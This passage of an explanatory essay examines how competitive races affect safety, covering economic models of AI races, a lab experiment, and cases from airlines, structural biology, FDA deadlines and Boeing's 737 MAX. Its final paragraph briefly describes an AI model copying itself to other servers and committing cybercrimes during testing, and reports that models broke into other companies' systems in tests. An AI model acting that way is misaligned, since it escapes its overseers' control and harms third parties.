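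Now suppose the weaker team's capability is 0.4. A leader that knows this can take full precautions and still win by 0.5 to 0.4, so the risk falls to zero. If it knew only its own capability, the risk would still be 25%. Information about a rival can therefore raise or lower the risk in a particular race. Averaged over all the capabilities that two teams might have, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

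| Importance of capability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Learning a rival's capability as well as one's own raises the risk in the second row and lowers it in the third, where the teams mind each other's success less. Adding competitors usually raises the risk. With five teams, a µ of 2 and an enmity of 1, it is 60% if nobody knows anything and about 67% in the other two cases.

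In this model, a publicity shock can do harm by revealing that a rival is close or by adding a team to the race. The model has no variable for whether the rival is an outsider, so a familiar competitor with the same capability and enmity would do as much harm. If Armstrong and colleagues' model explains Google's haste, an old rival could have caused it too.

The model is also winner-take-all, which makes the loss from finishing second unrealistically large. Google released Bard months after ChatGPT and kept its search business.

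### Close rivals and distant ones

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. It models two states racing to build a dangerous military technology, and adds a variable called decisiveness, *m*, for how reliably a lead turns into victory. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 99% if *m* is 50.

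When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners to win. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (*m*), which is how much a small lead improves a state's chances of winning. When decisiveness is low, a state has little reason to give up safety for a small lead. In one example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher.

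Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical examples include a well-known publicity shock, the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The United States had been working on a satellite without much urgency, but then hurried, failing in a test that December and succeeding in January. By contrast, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s and set off no such race. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

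Google's behavior in 2022 fits the model's account of close rivals. It already had a comparable chatbot, so it could hope to catch up by moving quickly, and it cut corners. Uber's behavior seems to contradict the model, because its cars were far behind Waymo's. Under the model, learning this should have made the race less intense, but Uber pushed for its cars to drive more miles.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because in the basic model only the winner can cause a disaster. If decisiveness is extremely high, enmity is 0.9 and the gap is wide, the leader takes full precautions and the laggard takes only a tenth as many. That does no harm if the laggard never uses its technology, but Uber was already using its own on public roads. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions count, and found that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's share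 of the risk grows. Each side then gets less of the benefit of its own caution.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outdo people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

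The model also has a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, though an executive who only wanted to sound responsible would do the same.

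Gan (2026) quantifies a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three competing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule on how much computing power they could use for research, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%.

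Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the strength of the competition so that labs would choose to race at the assumed speed. These figures therefore aren't evidence that competition makes labs hurry. The model is more useful for comparing policies if one already accepts that labs are racing.

Two models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down alone. According to the University of Chicago's account of a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should slow down too if the company can convincingly commit to slowing down. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and their response depends on how the prize works. Anthropic's decision to drop its unconditional promise to pause was partly a bet that rivals would not fully match a pause.

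Gan also found that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all immediately published their findings about capabilities, because none could then get ahead. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information. Labs can use a rival's published methods to catch up, whereas a product launch, which is mostly what ChatGPT's release was, shows them that they are behind but not how to close the gap.

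### An experiment with 338 people

All of these models assume that firms calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, watched what people actually did. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A player's earnings for the round depended on both choices:

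| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

A Safe choice also moved the player forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who went further won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize.

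A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing their earnings.

Fernández Domingos and Han's main predictions, which they had registered in advance, were wrong. People chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%. Their attitude to risk, measured in a separate task of choosing between gambles, didn't predict their choices either. The rules may partly explain the first result. Even with a maximum of 90%, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would win the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of a setback.

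An exploratory analysis covered 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe as if the rival had chosen Safe. If the player's chance of choosing Unsafe was 50% after the rival chose Safe, it would be about 65% after the rival chose Unsafe. The estimate barely changed when the researchers adjusted for the player's choice in the first round.

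The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely statistically significant after adjusting for the first-round choice and not significant without that adjustment. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had chosen Safe, a lead was estimated to make another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

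Exploratory results need repeating, because researchers who look at enough patterns will find some by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warned that their estimates don't isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next, since each choice reflects everything that came before. Because every player had a rival, the experiment can't show how much competition added to the risk-taking.

The experiment also had no incumbents or outsiders. The players knew from the start that they had a competitor, and the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A manager whose product may injure someone else has less to lose, but may feel more guilt.

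### Airlines facing Southwest

Airlines offer a better comparison, because a new competitor enters some routes and not others. The economists Jeffrey Prince and Daniel Simon found that established airlines' flights ran later when Southwest, a low-cost airline with a good punctuality record, started flying their routes or seemed likely to.

Mother Jones' *Chart of the Day* (2013) reports that the share of flights more than 15 minutes late rose from 18% to about 21%, and that the average journey eventually took two minutes longer. Dawn (2014) reports that late arrivals rose by an average of 3.2 percentage points within a year of Southwest's entry.

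Journeys began to lengthen about a year before Southwest started flying, which makes it harder to be sure that Southwest was the cause. The incumbents may have seen it coming and begun to cut costs. But something else could have caused both the longer journeys and Southwest's arrival. If Southwest chose cities where air travel was growing, for instance, busier airports might have delayed everyone's flights.

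These results bear on whether any competitor would have the same effect. Prince and Simon (2010), in *Do Incumbents Improve Service Quality in Response to Entry?*, found no notable response when Continental, an established airline with average punctuality, entered a route or threatened to. They first took this as a sign that incumbents were leaving customers who care about punctuality to Southwest and competing on something else. They were less sure in the 2015 version, which covered more airlines, because incumbents' punctuality worsened only when the newcomer was a low-cost airline (Southwest, JetBlue or AirTran). That could also mean incumbents were saving money for a price war.

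So the kind of competitor mattered, but probably because of its low costs and not because it was unfamiliar, since Southwest had been flying for decades. Late flights are also an inconvenience rather than a safety problem, and nothing in the study suggests that the incumbents skimped on maintenance.

### Scientists in a hurry

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to measure how racing affects quality. Scientists deposit their results in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. The scores are objective, so a laboratory's reputation can't raise them.

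Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They compared promising proteins, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. The promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished the structures of promising proteins more than two months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

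Work on promising proteins might be worse because those proteins are harder to study. To check, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose government-funded scientists aim to cover a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, these groups' quality should have fallen as much on promising proteins as other groups' did, but it fell less. In a separate survey experiment, researchers from several sciences said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks if they believed a project was very competitive.

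This evidence is stronger than any from the car or AI companies because it includes people who did similar work without the same pressure to be first. It also shows that competition can lower quality without an outsider or a publicity shock, since the competing teams were all structural biologists and usually couldn't see one another's progress.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. A software company can often fix a rushed product for less than it costs a biologist to repeat an experiment, but the fix can't undo injuries the product has already caused.

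### Drug approvals and deadlines

Google gave the executive in charge of Bard a 100-day deadline. The effect of a deadline is easier to study at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has official target dates for deciding on new drugs. The FDA has no rivals, so researchers can use its record to separate the effect of time pressure from that of competition.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that drug approvals pile up just before review deadlines. Carpenter had earlier concluded that drugs approved just before the deadline caused more safety problems than those approved after it. One drug approved just before its deadline was Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

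The FDA disagreed and quickly published its own figures, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Last-minute approvals had led to slightly more withdrawals in these figures too, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The agency's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, said it wouldn't approve a drug that wasn't ready. Carpenter's team rechecked its statistics and stood by them. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later disputed the 2012 analysis as well, in *Time Enough for Safety*.

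Safety withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs can determine whether a difference is statistically significant. Reviewers may also leave the most difficult drugs until last, in which case those drugs would have caused more problems even with a longer review. The evidence that approvals pile up before deadlines is much stronger than the evidence that this causes harm. Still, the pile-up shows that a deadline can change when reviewers approve a drug, which is a reason to ask what happened in the last week before any launch.

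### Boeing and Airbus

Boeing's 737 MAX is the clearest case of a hurried response to a familiar rival. Boeing and Airbus had competed for decades when Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient A320 in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering a new plane, but the next month it committed to putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

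The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing let the software act on data from a single sensor, although the plane had two. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Investigators for the US House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had been under tremendous financial pressure to compete with the new Airbus. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators, and had promised Southwest a discount of $1 million a plane if such training proved necessary. That gave Boeing's managers a reason to play down the new software. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work on the regulator's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure.

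This pattern resembles what happened at Uber and Google, but no outsider was involved. American's order was still arguably a publicity shock, because it suddenly showed Boeing's managers and investors that a loyal customer would leave. If so, Boeing's case suggests that the threat of losing customers matters more than who poses it.

But haste explains only part of what went wrong. The 737 MAX first carried passengers in 2017, so Boeing had nearly six years to notice that it was relying on one sensor. Many critics trace Boeing's problems to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which, they argue, managers put finance ahead of engineering. On that view, Boeing was already careless, and competition from Airbus exposed the carelessness rather than causing it.

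### When customers can see the danger

Competition can also make products safer, because a company that neglects safety loses sales if buyers can tell which product is more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) include this effect in a race model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. They call the performance a company gives up to make its product safe a "safety tax", and suggest that the tax may be small or disappear where only safe products sell. Their example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if they thought it might crash.

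They add that a company also trades usefulness against safety when it decides where its product may operate. A car that drives itself on city streets as well as highways is more useful but harder to make safe. GM gave up some usefulness for safety when it restricted Super Cruise to limited-access freeways, while Tesla let drivers use Autopilot almost anywhere.

Trout (2025) reviewed the economic theory on competition and product safety in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* and found mixed results. When customers can easily switch between similar products, companies may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than it is worth. The less customers can tell about a product's safety, the further companies' precautions tend to fall below the best level. Competition can also discourage safety research that companies must pay for upfront, because each company has fewer sales to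 spread the cost over.

Trout's main argument is that insurers can correct some of these failures. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in that argument, but his example from the car industry is a good one. Insurers jointly paid for an institute that publishes crash ratings, which let buyers compare cars on crash safety, a quality that had been hidden from them.

Airlines seem to have responded to low-cost competitors as this theory would predict. *Product Quality Choices and Competition* (2019) found that established airlines put fewer seats in their planes and gave more of the space to first and business class. Passengers can see legroom, or look it up before booking, more easily than they can judge the chance of a delay on a particular flight. A low-cost competitor could therefore lead an airline to improve its seats but let its punctuality slip.

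AI companies face similar incentives. Users quickly notice if a chatbot is rude or refuses a harmless request, and they can switch to another in minutes. They can't easily see whether its developer spent six months or six days testing whether it would help someone make biological weapons. Competition should therefore reduce rudeness and needless refusals more reliably than it improves those tests, unless outsiders can check the tests and publish what they find.

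Even perfectly informed customers may not protect people who aren't customers. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's users from accidents that hurt others, and finds that market pressure works better against the first kind. The death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber, was of the second kind. One of Trout's examples of harm to others, from 2025, was an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The following year, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' systems during tests, before any customer could choose a safer product.
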